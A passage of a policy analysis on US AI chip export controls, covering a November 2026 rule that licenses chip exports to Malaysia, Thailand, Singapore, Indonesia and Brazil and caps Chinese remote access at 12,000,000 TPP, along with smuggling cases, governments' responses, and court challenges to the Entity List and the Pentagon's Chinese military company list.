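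Some governments also joined Pax Silica, a grouping the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026, and India in February. Governments may well have hoped that membership would help them get chips. But the declaration included no promise of licences, and BIS did not mention Pax Silica among its reasons for favouring the UAE in July. Members also had other motives, such as reducing their dependence on Chinese minerals.

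Chinese chips were another option. On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by the end of 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day, and the trade ministry said the project was private. BIS had dropped the tiers on 13 May, six days before the announcement, so the plan was probably not a reaction to Malaysia's low tier. BIS had also warned companies that day that using Ascend chips could break American export rules. It first said this applied "anywhere in the world", but soon removed the phrase. The warning and the American criticism that followed Teo's speech may explain why her office withdrew the remarks, though it gave no reason.

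Huawei also had few chips to offer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most or all of them in China. A state could use a Huawei order as a signal in negotiations, but Huawei could not have replaced the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year reportedly on offer to the UAE.

Malaysia's later conduct is better evidence of what makes a government tighten its controls. In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because it suspected smuggling to China. On 14 July Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips. The threat of restrictions probably mattered a great deal, and a permit rule does little unless customs officers enforce it. But Malaysia knew that Washington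 was worried about smuggling, and its new rule addressed that directly.

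## The November 2026 rule naming five countries

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that put Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil under a licence requirement. The department had drafted restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand sixteen months earlier. BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, so it took effect three days later, before the public had commented on it. BIS said it chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion, but it described that risk in two different ways. The same rule set a limit on Chinese companies' remote use of chips that is precise enough for a data-centre operator to work out which server would break it.

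### What the rule changed

Sellers now need a licence to export or re-export advanced chips to any of the five countries, or to transfer them within one. A Malaysian dealer may therefore need two licences, one to bring in a server from Taiwan and another to sell it to a university in Kuala Lumpur.

Chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) states that the seller has to report these transactions, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, while a Malaysian or German competitor nearby waits for a licence. The security argument for the exemption is that an American parent company answers to American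 courts and has a great deal to lose. But the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage, and the five governments may suspect that this was part of the purpose.

Companies that design chips in the five countries may also find it harder to get them made. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless someone shows otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security left designers in places that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This could affect a Singaporean start-up designing a chip for a purpose other than data centres, even if it has never bought an Nvidia chip.

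The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule's summary includes no matching procedure for removing one and does not identify whom a listed government should ask about removal. BIS could remove a country by amending the regulation again.

BIS also warned every country, listed or not, that it would watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It said it might respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements or lowering a country's status in the export-control system. It might also blacklist foreign companies or temporarily bar exports to them. A government could reasonably wonder whether "tolerate" means only refusing to prosecute a known smuggler, or also having too few customs officers to find one.

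The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips, along with several exemptions and the controls on model weights, and restored the older licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Exporters no longer have to work out which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule still apply, a question that had caused much trouble over the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

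The public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS did not have to ask for comments and can keep the rule unchanged. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that it was "still an interim rule" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). A company that expects changes has some reason to delay expensive decisions, though it needs licences in the meantime.

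It is also unclear who chose the countries. In a press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits the National Security Council and the Treasury with ordering and writing the rule. (Under an executive order, the government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in such documents.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, attributes the finding about the five countries to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. If Treasury or White House officials made the assessment, BIS staff may not know the answers to a foreign trade ministry's questions about it.

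### "Higher-than-normal" and "unacceptable"

In the rule's summary, BIS said the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In the background section a few pages later, it said they are places with an "unacceptable risk of diversion", which is a different test.

Calling a risk higher than normal means comparing a country with others. Normal might mean the world average, the typical country or what officials would expect of a port of that size. If it means the world average, a country could halve its losses and still fail because every other country had done the same. Whether a risk is unacceptable depends on what the United States will tolerate. Officials might accept a fairly high risk in a country that hosts American bases, and refuse a normal one in a country that buys so many chips that even a small leak would matter.

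How officials measure risk also matters. Suppose one country imports 200,000 chips a year and loses 1% of them to smugglers, while another imports 5,000 and loses 10%. The second country has the worse rate, but it loses only 500 chips, while the first loses 2,000. A large trading hub such as Singapore would want to know which figure officials were using. If they count total losses, a hub could have excellent customs officers and still be on the list because of its size.

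In the summary and the opening of the background section, BIS does not say how many diverted chips, or what share of imports, would make a risk unacceptable or higher than normal. In those passages, it also cites no shipment, company or weak law in any of the five countries, and it does not tell a government how to get off the list or when its placement will be reviewed. The press statement does not mention the five countries.

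Even so, the stated reason is more useful than what capped countries learned from the Diffusion Rule, which left Portugal unsure whether to hire customs inspectors or build data centres. Malaysia can at least conclude from the November rule that the official concern is chips being diverted out of the country, so starting with its customs service would be sensible.

But the meaning of "diversion" has become less clear. For years a Chinese company could rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre without diverting them, because the chips stayed where they were. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia would need to respond quite differently depending on whether officials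 counted Chinese tenants against it, which BIS had long treated as outside its rules, or only missing chips. Morrison Foerster describes as "contestable" some of BIS's current claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely.

### The limit on remote access

The rule's other main requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see next, are exempt.

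TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so the calculation is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit therefore allows 757 H100s, which come to 11,984,824 TPP. One more would bring the total to 12,000,656, which is over the limit. Operators usually buy H100s in servers of eight, so an operator could give its Chinese customers at most 94 servers without a licence. The limit allows fewer of the newer chips: about 330 B200s or 200 GB300s, by the conversion that CSIS applied to the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so at most two full racks would fit within the limit.

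The allowance of 757 chips is less than half of the 1,700 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer import each year under the small-order exemption. Developers train leading models on many thousands of chips, so a Chinese company could not train one with 757, but it could still adapt an existing model or run one for its customers.

| | Licence for the five countries | Licence for remote access |
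|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Buyers in five named countries, unless they have an American parent | Data centres anywhere that serve companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau |
| Criterion | Risk of diversion | Computing power supplied to those companies |
| Threshold | "Higher-than-normal" or "unacceptable" | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Who has the facts needed to apply it | US officials | The operator, from its equipment and customer records |
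| How to avoid needing a licence | Not explained in the summary or the opening of the background section | Supply less computing power to those companies |

An honest operator can write a ceiling of 94 servers into a Chinese customer's contract, set its software to refuse any more and keep the records for an inspector. A seller can ask to see those records before shipping the chips. The operator doesn't have to turn away every Chinese customer for fear of breaking the rule. Operators that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

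A Chinese developer can plan around it too. If it rents 94 servers in each of three data centres, it has 2,256 H100s, about three times the limit, though no single site exceeds the limit. BIS anticipated this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The developer's total of almost 36 million TPP counts against the limit if the three sites are linked in this way, but apparently not if they belong to three unrelated companies and have no such link.

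Chips that are training one large model have to exchange results constantly, which is much slower between distant sites than within one building. The limit therefore makes training harder even for a developer that evades it by splitting up its chips. It does much less to stop a developer from running a finished model, because each site can serve different users independently.

Customers can make the most of the allowance in other ways. TPP measures speed rather than total work, so a customer that uses 757 chips all year gets as much computing done as one that uses 1,514 for six months, but only the second customer's operator needs a licence. TPP also ignores memory. The Nvidia H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it runs large models better. A customer might also describe its work as product recommendations when it is training something else. Operators may find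 it much harder to tell what a customer is running than to count the servers it uses.

These are real weaknesses, but outsiders can find them and suggest repairs because the limit is public. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the figure and on how BIS adds up linked sites. A chip company could argue that 12,000,000 is too low because a few new racks will soon exceed it. A security researcher could argue that it is too high, or that BIS should also count memory. The Malaysian government would find it much harder to comment on whether its risk of diversion is higher than normal. It could describe its customs controls, but it would not know which finding to rebut.

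BIS might reply that a country's risk can't be reduced to a number the way computing power can. That is largely true, because officials must judge whether prosecutors are serious and whether a ministry will keep its promises. But they could still say which kinds of evidence they consider, or how many confirmed diversions in a year would prompt a review.

### Smuggling cases that may explain the choice

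The most obvious explanation for several of the placements is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to Ang, it allegedly used its subsidiaries in the region to pass more than $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

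The case became a political scandal in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. BIS released the rule days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing and may have affected the list, but it can't explain the whole rule, which Wiley describes as long-awaited. US officials had suspected smuggling through Malaysia and Thailand since at least July 2025.

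Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026, after the FBI asked for help tracing the chips. They found unused server racks with the graphics processors missing, which suggests nobody had installed the chips. The Straits Times reported the discovery on the day BIS released the rule. US officials had presumably known about it for some time.

Other cases fit the list. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had passed through the country to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Quartz (2026) reported that the concern in May 2026 over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also involved countries such as Malaysia.

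An outsider could have guessed four of the five countries from these cases. Brazil is much harder to explain. It is far from the South-East Asian smuggling routes, and the Megaspeed allegations concern subsidiaries in Asia. US officials may know of a Brazilian smuggling case that they have not made public. They may have worried about Chinese investment in Brazilian data centres, or wanted leverage in a trade dispute. Brazil would need customs inspectors to deal with smuggling, ownership rules to deal with Chinese investment, and trade negotiators to deal with a dispute.

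The omissions are also hard to interpret. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* used Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, all busy trading hubs, as examples when it explained that Chinese-owned buyers needed licences wherever they were. Yet BIS had improved the UAE's position in July, partly because of its military help and investments. A Singaporean official could reasonably ask whether Singapore had a worse diversion problem than the UAE or had offered less.

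Washington has good reason to withhold its file on Megaspeed while the FBI is still tracing chips, because the people involved could use a detailed list of suspicious shipments to work out which records to destroy. BIS could still publish the standard it used for all five countries.

### How the five governments responded

The day after BIS released the rule, Singapore's digital and trade ministries called the country a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law. They said they did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, including export controls. They were also discussing the rule's scope and implementation with US authorities and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to chips, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

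The ministries did not publicly ask why Singapore was on the list. They may have asked in private, or thought that Megaspeed made the answer obvious. Asking for trusted access for companies was also practical, because Singapore might persuade Washington to approve particular companies long before it could get a judgement about the whole country withdrawn.

The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported on 18 November that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data-centre services to third parties. His ministry was also investigating whether importers had re-exported chips. Malaysia asked for the importers' names, which an investigator would need far more than a definition of normal risk. But it refused to limit investors from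 outside the United States, which is understandable because it had attracted Chinese as well as American data-centre tenants and would lose business if it turned some of them away.

In The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026), industry leaders and economists called for clearer guidance and support for Malaysian companies that now had to deal with American licences.

Thailand made the most direct promise. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government was "prepared" for the rule. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment", she said, and promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centres. She evidently understood the American concern even though no finding about Thailand had been published. She did not say how many inspectors there would be or what they would check.

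Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect their operations and investment. In CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026), analysts warned that the rule could discourage investment. Indonesia was listed even though its officials had helped the FBI beforehand. If they conclude that their raid supplied the evidence against them, they may be slower to help next time. If BIS gives countries credit for cooperating with investigations, it could have reduced that risk by saying so.

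The Brazilian government said it was assessing the impact, while the country's press guessed at the reason for the listing.

### Did the listing make anyone enforce more?

BIS listed Malaysia because of diversion, but the listing did not start the country's own investigation, though it may have added urgency. On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs officers to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country and, if so, whether they had done it lawfully. Malaysia looks like the best case for the rule only if that announcement is overlooked, because the ministry was then investigating within days of the listing.

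The threat of a listing may have prompted Malaysia to act. The Megaspeed scandal was already in the news, and by 14 November The Star had published an article on how American chip curbs threatened South-East Asia's AI boom. Malaysia had reacted in much the same way in July 2025, when it introduced export permits within days of a report that Washington was drafting restrictions. This is reasonable evidence that the prospect of losing access to chips can prompt a government to act, but it does not support keeping the criteria secret, because on both occasions Malaysia knew what Washington was worried about.

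Thailand made its promise after the rule, so it is better evidence for the effect of the listing itself. But it is only a promise, and Thailand had known since 2025 that it was under suspicion. To show that vagueness helped, one would want evidence that Thailand took precautions it would have skipped if BIS had named a specific standard, and nobody has reported any.

The argument that missing reasons hindered compliance is also weaker than it looks. Singapore wanted to discuss scope and implementation, Malaysia asked about licences and third-party services, and Malaysian companies asked for guidance. These are mostly questions about how the rule works, which even a full account of why BIS chose Malaysia would not have answered. Malaysia's request for importers' names is stronger evidence, because without them its investigators might search the wrong warehouses. But Malaysia was missing evidence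 about particular companies, which Washington could supply privately.

The lack of stated reasons may have done the most harm in Brazil. The four Asian governments could read about Megaspeed or earlier smuggling cases and make a good guess at why they were named, but Brazil had less information to guess from. In the model of effort under a hidden threshold, a government that doubts whether its efforts will count has little reason to make them, and Brazil had no obvious way to know which ones would. If its government does nothing for a year, however, that could also be because Brazil is less worried about losing access to chips.

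By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks. Neither the grace period for qualifying shipments already in transit nor the 90 days for existing data centres had ended. Applicants had hardly had time to prepare licence applications, let alone receive decisions. Customs officers could open more crates within two weeks, but they would need much longer to find out whether fewer chips were reaching China. In the meantime, smugglers might move to a country that was not on the list.

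## The US Entity List and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

A country's tier decides only part of what its companies can buy, because the United States also restricts individual foreign companies. BIS keeps the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies, institutions and people to whom nobody may send certain goods under US export controls without a licence. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, which mainly shuts them out of US government business. Officials choose names for both lists on national security grounds, often using secret evidence. Companies on the Pentagon's list can challenge the decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies on the Entity List generally can't do. Comparing the two lists therefore gives a rough idea of what happens when officials have to produce their evidence and when they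 don't.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

To add a foreign party to the Entity List under § 744.11 of the export regulations, BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The section gives five examples, including support for terrorism, obstruction of an inspection and conduct that risks breaking the export rules. The examples are not exhaustive, so officials can list a company for other conduct. BIS (2008) introduced this broad standard together with a right to ask for removal.

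A server dealer can learn from the Entity List standard that it should never turn away an inspector, but not how many missing servers amount to a significant risk. The dealer could also qualify for listing through no fault of its own if its government keeps inspectors out.

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies are on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and from the Treasury where appropriate. It can add a company by majority vote, which takes three votes when only the four regular members are voting. Removing a company requires a unanimous vote, so any one member can block it. The stricter rule for removal makes sense if officials think removing a real smuggler from the list does more harm than restricting an innocent dealer, but it also makes mistakes hard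 to correct.

The committee has to name the regulation it relied on, and each Entity List entry gives the licence requirement and the review policy. BIS usually adds a short reason in the Federal Register, often the same one for several companies, but does not publish the evidence. If BIS instead sends an exporter a private letter about a customer, the customer may not know that it is restricted.

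### An appeal, step by step

Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds Tarn Systems, a hypothetical dealer in Lorvia, to the Entity List for diverting servers to the Chinese military. Tarn doesn't know which servers BIS means. Under § 744.16, it can send a written request for removal, with reasons, to the chair of the End-User Review Committee. The rules don't provide for a hearing or give Tarn a right to see the file before it sends the request.

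The chair sends the request to every member agency, and the committee votes within 30 days of the chair sending it, unless all its members agree to postpone. The rules set no deadline for the chair to send the request, so Tarn could wait longer than 30 days for a vote.

BIS may remove a company from the Entity List if it has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. A dealer that diverted servers can fire the manager responsible, hire a compliance officer and offer its records for inspection. A dealer that BIS confused with another company will find removal harder, because it never diverted servers and so can't show that it has stopped.

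If Commerce, State and Energy vote for removal and Defense votes against, Tarn stays on the list. Any of the three agencies that voted for removal, but not Tarn itself, could take the case to a higher interagency committee, then to a board and finally to the President. Decisions above the first committee need not be unanimous. The reply Tarn eventually receives must include the decision and a statement that it is final, but need not include the reasons. The rules don't stop Tarn from applying again, but without the reasons it would have to guess what to change.

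Tarn might also benefit from the committee's own review of the list, which BIS says happens every year. Members are supposed to check whether the grounds for each listing still apply and whether the name and address are correct.

The rules do not require BIS to publish how many companies ask to be removed from the Entity List, how many succeed or how long they wait. Without those figures, Tarn can't tell whether asking for removal is likely to work, and outsiders can't tell whether companies from allied countries get off the list more easily.

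Single cases are a poor guide to how long other companies will wait. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (November 2025) reported that one Chinese entity had come off the list. It also reported on Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor of components. BIS had listed Arrow subsidiaries in China and Hong Kong that October, then let Arrow resume normal business ten days after the company took action. The agencies can therefore act within days when they want to, but a small Lorvian dealer without Arrow's lawyers and contacts should probably expect a longer wait.

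### What a court can still decide

Because of the 2018 exemption for export controls, a company that loses before the committee usually can't ask a judge whether the agency had adequate evidence and gave a rational explanation.

Companies have little room to challenge an Entity List decision in court, as *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022) shows. The US government listed Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, because it believed the company used forced labour, which the company denied. Changji Esquel couldn't bring an ordinary claim, so it argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had exceeded its legal powers. To win on that ground, a company has to show that officials broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Changji Esquel said Congress had not authorised listings over human rights. The federal appeals court in Washington thought this argument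 was unlikely to succeed, because the statute covers threats to US foreign policy and protecting human rights can be part of foreign policy.

The court didn't need to decide whether anyone at the factory had been forced to work. A company could have excellent evidence that BIS had its facts wrong and still lose, because a factual mistake is rarely a clear breach of the statute.

Constitutional claims also remain available, but a foreign company generally needs property or a substantial presence in the United States to bring one. The same appeals court held in 2002, in a case against Libya, that a foreign state is not a "person" with a constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure. Lorvia therefore couldn't use that right to demand the evidence behind its tier.

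There are respectable reasons for keeping judges from reviewing listings. Judges have less experience than officials in weighing intelligence, and a smuggler could keep buying chips if a court suspended its listing during a long case. These reasons support deferring to officials and being cautious about suspending a listing, but they are less persuasive as reasons for having nobody outside the listing agencies check the facts.

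### The Pentagon's list

Since 1998, Congress has required the Defense Department to identify companies with ties to the Chinese military. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law established the current list. It had 188 companies by August 2026, according to *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* (Xiao, 2026).

| | Entity List | Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Sellers need a licence to supply the company | The company can't win Defense Department contracts or some other federal money |
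| Ground for listing | Conduct, or a significant risk of conduct, against US security or foreign policy interests | Specified ties to the Chinese military or state bodies, or a contribution to China's defence industry |
| Published reason | The regulation relied on, usually with a short explanation | A justification for each company, under a 2024 amendment |
| Review of the facts in court | Mostly excluded | Available, with deference to officials |

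Being on the Pentagon's list doesn't by itself stop anyone from selling a company chips. It can still do great damage, partly because some customers react more strongly than the law requires. It also makes lobbying harder, because the Defense Department may not contract with anyone whose lobbyist also represents a listed company. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reported that Washington's most powerful lobbying firms rushed to drop Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies. Alibaba won a ruling on the ban in October 2026.

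### Xiaomi and Luokung

The Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi in January 2021 under an earlier version of the law, when listing meant American investors would have to sell their shares. Xiaomi sued, and the department had to give its reasons. These were mainly the company's investment in 5G networks and artificial intelligence, and an award that the Chinese industry ministry had given its founder, Lei Jun.

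In March 2021, Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the Pentagon's listing of Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had cited Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award given to its founder. Contreras found this evidence weak because many civilian companies invest in those technologies and more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including some from infant formula companies. In May he also blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping company. In both cases he interpreted "affiliated" with the military to mean something close to effective control, which the Pentagon had not shown. The Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list in May.

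The evidence in these files was weak, but nobody outside the government could have known that from the list. The government responded by collecting better evidence, but Congress also made the test easier to meet. In December 2024, Congress extended Section 1260H to companies "affiliated with" a longer list of Chinese bodies and defined affiliation as "close formal or informal association", which a company can have without anyone controlling it.

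### The right to see unclassified evidence

Xiaomi saw the Pentagon's evidence only after it had been listed and had sued. The idea that a company should see some of the evidence earlier owes much to *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon, near a US Navy training site. On the advice of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The appeals court in Washington held that Ralls had a right to know about the decision in advance, see the unclassified evidence and answer it. The court did not review the President's judgement about the risk, and it let the government keep its classified evidence secret.

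In August 2026 the same court applied this reasoning to the Pentagon's list. Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for cars, had been on the list since January 2024. After Hesai sued, the Pentagon withdrew the listing in October 2024 and immediately listed the company again, with additional grounds and evidence that Hesai had no chance to see first.

A lower court upheld the second listing in July 2025. According to MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman thought any lack of notice had not harmed Hesai, since the company had sent letters in March and April 2024 rebutting the department's main points. Writing for the appeals court in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia disagreed because Hesai could not have tailored those letters to evidence that the department only used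 months later.

The Pentagon defended secrecy much as officials defend it for chip controls, saying that a company that knew a listing was coming might hide its ownership or move assets into new firms. Garcia accepted that this risk could justify delay in a particular case, but the department had not explained why it applied to Hesai. Hesai was publicly traded and already knew that the Pentagon had listed it once.

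That answer wouldn't fit every company on the Entity List. If BIS warned Tarn three weeks ahead, Tarn could use those weeks to buy servers. Garcia discussed an older case in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. A dealer with an open order for chips is in much the same position. The danger passes once the listing takes effect, so BIS could list Tarn without warning and send it the unclassified evidence the next day.

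Hesai won the right to a fair procedure, but the court left it on the Pentagon's list while the department corrected its mistake. By then, the Pentagon had already listed Hesai again, in June 2026.

### Where DJI lost and won

The Pentagon had listed DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, since 2022. In January 2025 it renewed the listing without publishing a reason and gave DJI a partly blacked-out report. According to the law firm White & Case, the lower court found no proof that the Chinese Communist Party indirectly owned DJI but upheld the listing in 2025 on other grounds.

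In August 2026, Judge Garcia's appeal opinion in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* accepted the finding that DJI received Chinese government help. The Defense Department's evidence was a news article reporting that a state planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", which enjoyed tax breaks and subsidies. DJI argued that the article showed only that it was eligible for benefits, not that it had received any. The court thought the department could reasonably infer that DJI had received benefits.

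DJI also asked why the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same status and made products with military uses. Garcia replied that officials didn't have to investigate every similar company before listing one. A country that asked why its neighbour was in a better tier could expect much the same answer. A public list makes inconsistency easy to suspect, but a court won't necessarily overturn a decision because of it.

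DJI's due process claim also failed, although Hesai's succeeded four days later. Hesai pointed to the federal contracts and grants that a listed company automatically loses. DJI argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe of a company with about 90% of the world's consumer drone market.

DJI did win on one point. The Pentagon had concluded that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry, but had blacked out its whole explanation apart from the heading. The lower court had built a justification from other parts of the report. Garcia held that judges can't supply reasons for an agency, and sent the question back for the lower court to review the classified version. The government may therefore keep its explanation from DJI, but a judge has to read it before upholding the finding.

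### A one-sentence reason and the error behind it

The case of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, is the best evidence of what disclosure can achieve. The company tried for almost two years to answer the Pentagon's concerns. It briefed officials in August 2024 and again in November 2025, without knowing that the deputy defence secretary had already told Congress the company should go on the list. In May 2026 it asked for the reasons under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Pentagon replied only that it would miss the deadline.

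The Pentagon listed WuXi on 8 June 2026 and published a one-sentence justification. It stated that a body supervising China's state-owned companies indirectly owned WuXi, and that WuXi had indirect ties to the Chinese military and the agency overseeing defence technology. WuXi sued three days later and only then saw parts of the internal report.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) describes the Pentagon's evidence for listing the company. For ownership, the Pentagon relied on a 5.32% stake that a state-owned aviation group supposedly held through an investment fund. For ties to the technology agency, it cited five studies or sets of studies with universities that the agency supervises. For ties to the military, it cited a single study with an army hospital.

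According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), the court found that officials had confused the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned. The two can be very different. For example, a $100 million fund that puts 5.32% of its money into a $10 billion company owns about 0.05% of that company.

Chief Judge James Boasberg concluded on 7 August that WuXi's listing was probably unlawful and blocked it. The department had said that each of its three grounds was enough on its own, so WuXi had to cast doubt on all of them. The company won the order 57 days after filing suit, and the Pentagon removed it from the list in November.

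The published sentence contained no clue to the mistake. WuXi repeatedly denied that the Chinese state owned it, but it couldn't point out that someone had misread a percentage until it saw the percentage. If the listing of Malaysia or Brazil in November 2026 were based on a misread shipping record, their governments would have the same difficulty.

WuXi lost business while it was listed. The law barred Defense Department contracts, but within weeks private customers and suppliers had also cancelled contracts with the company. WuXi earned about 70% of its 2025 revenue from American customers. Some of those who cancelled may have been preparing for a further law that could restrict their use of listed biotechnology companies in federally funded work.

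WuXi may return to the list. The department removed it "without prejudice" to listing it again (Zhang, 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*), and the judge left room for a new listing if the department explained its evidence accurately (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction*). That is a modest demand, because the Pentagon had to disclose ownership records and published studies, and nothing in the three grounds suggests that doing so put an informant at risk.

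### The 60-day clock for inspections

Company lists can also put pressure on governments. BIS officials conduct end-use checks abroad, visiting buyers to confirm that controlled goods are where they should be. In China they need the commerce ministry's cooperation, and for about two years before October 2022 they could do hardly any checks there.

On 7 October 2022 Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, published a policy with two deadlines. If a government prevented a check on a company for 60 days after BIS asked for it, BIS would put the company on the Unverified List, a milder list of buyers it has been unable to check. If the government prevented the check for another 60 days, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List. BIS also added a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" to the grounds for listing in § 744.11.

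The policy punishes companies for their government's actions, which is hard on a company that would willingly admit inspectors, but it also gives that company a strong reason to press its own ministry. The policy also specified what Beijing had to do and by when, whereas none of the chip tiers specified this for a country that wanted to move up.

BIS put 31 Chinese companies and institutions on the Unverified List the same day, so their 60 days ran out on 6 December. China allowed the checks. In mid-December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese names from the list after successful checks, and it removed 27 more in August 2023.

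The timing in 2022 is good evidence that the policy mattered. Beijing had allowed hardly any checks for two years, then permitted a good number within about ten weeks when its companies faced a specific loss on a set date. But the United States also imposed sweeping chip controls on China on the same day as the policy, Presidents Biden and Xi met in November, and China began to lift the pandemic restrictions that had made visits difficult. The removals of August 2023 are weaker evidence, because BIS announced them days before the US commerce secretary travelled to Beijing, and both governments wanted the visit to go well.

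Russia faced the same deadline but kept preventing checks, so in December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List. A clear deadline works only if a government still has something to lose. Russia was at war in Ukraine and already under severe export controls, so it had little to gain from admitting inspectors.

A private ultimatum might have worked on Beijing just as well. Publication probably helped by letting Chinese companies read the policy and lobby their ministry before the deadline, and it doesn't seem to have done any harm. The published threshold left little room for gaming, because a government could meet it only by letting inspectors in. BIS withheld the details that needed secrecy, namely which companies it chose to inspect and what it suspected them of.

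### The 50% rule and the companies nobody named

For years the Entity List restricted only the companies it named. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and sellers could often supply the subsidiary without a licence until BIS found and listed it. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. The United States already had a similar rule for financial sanctions.

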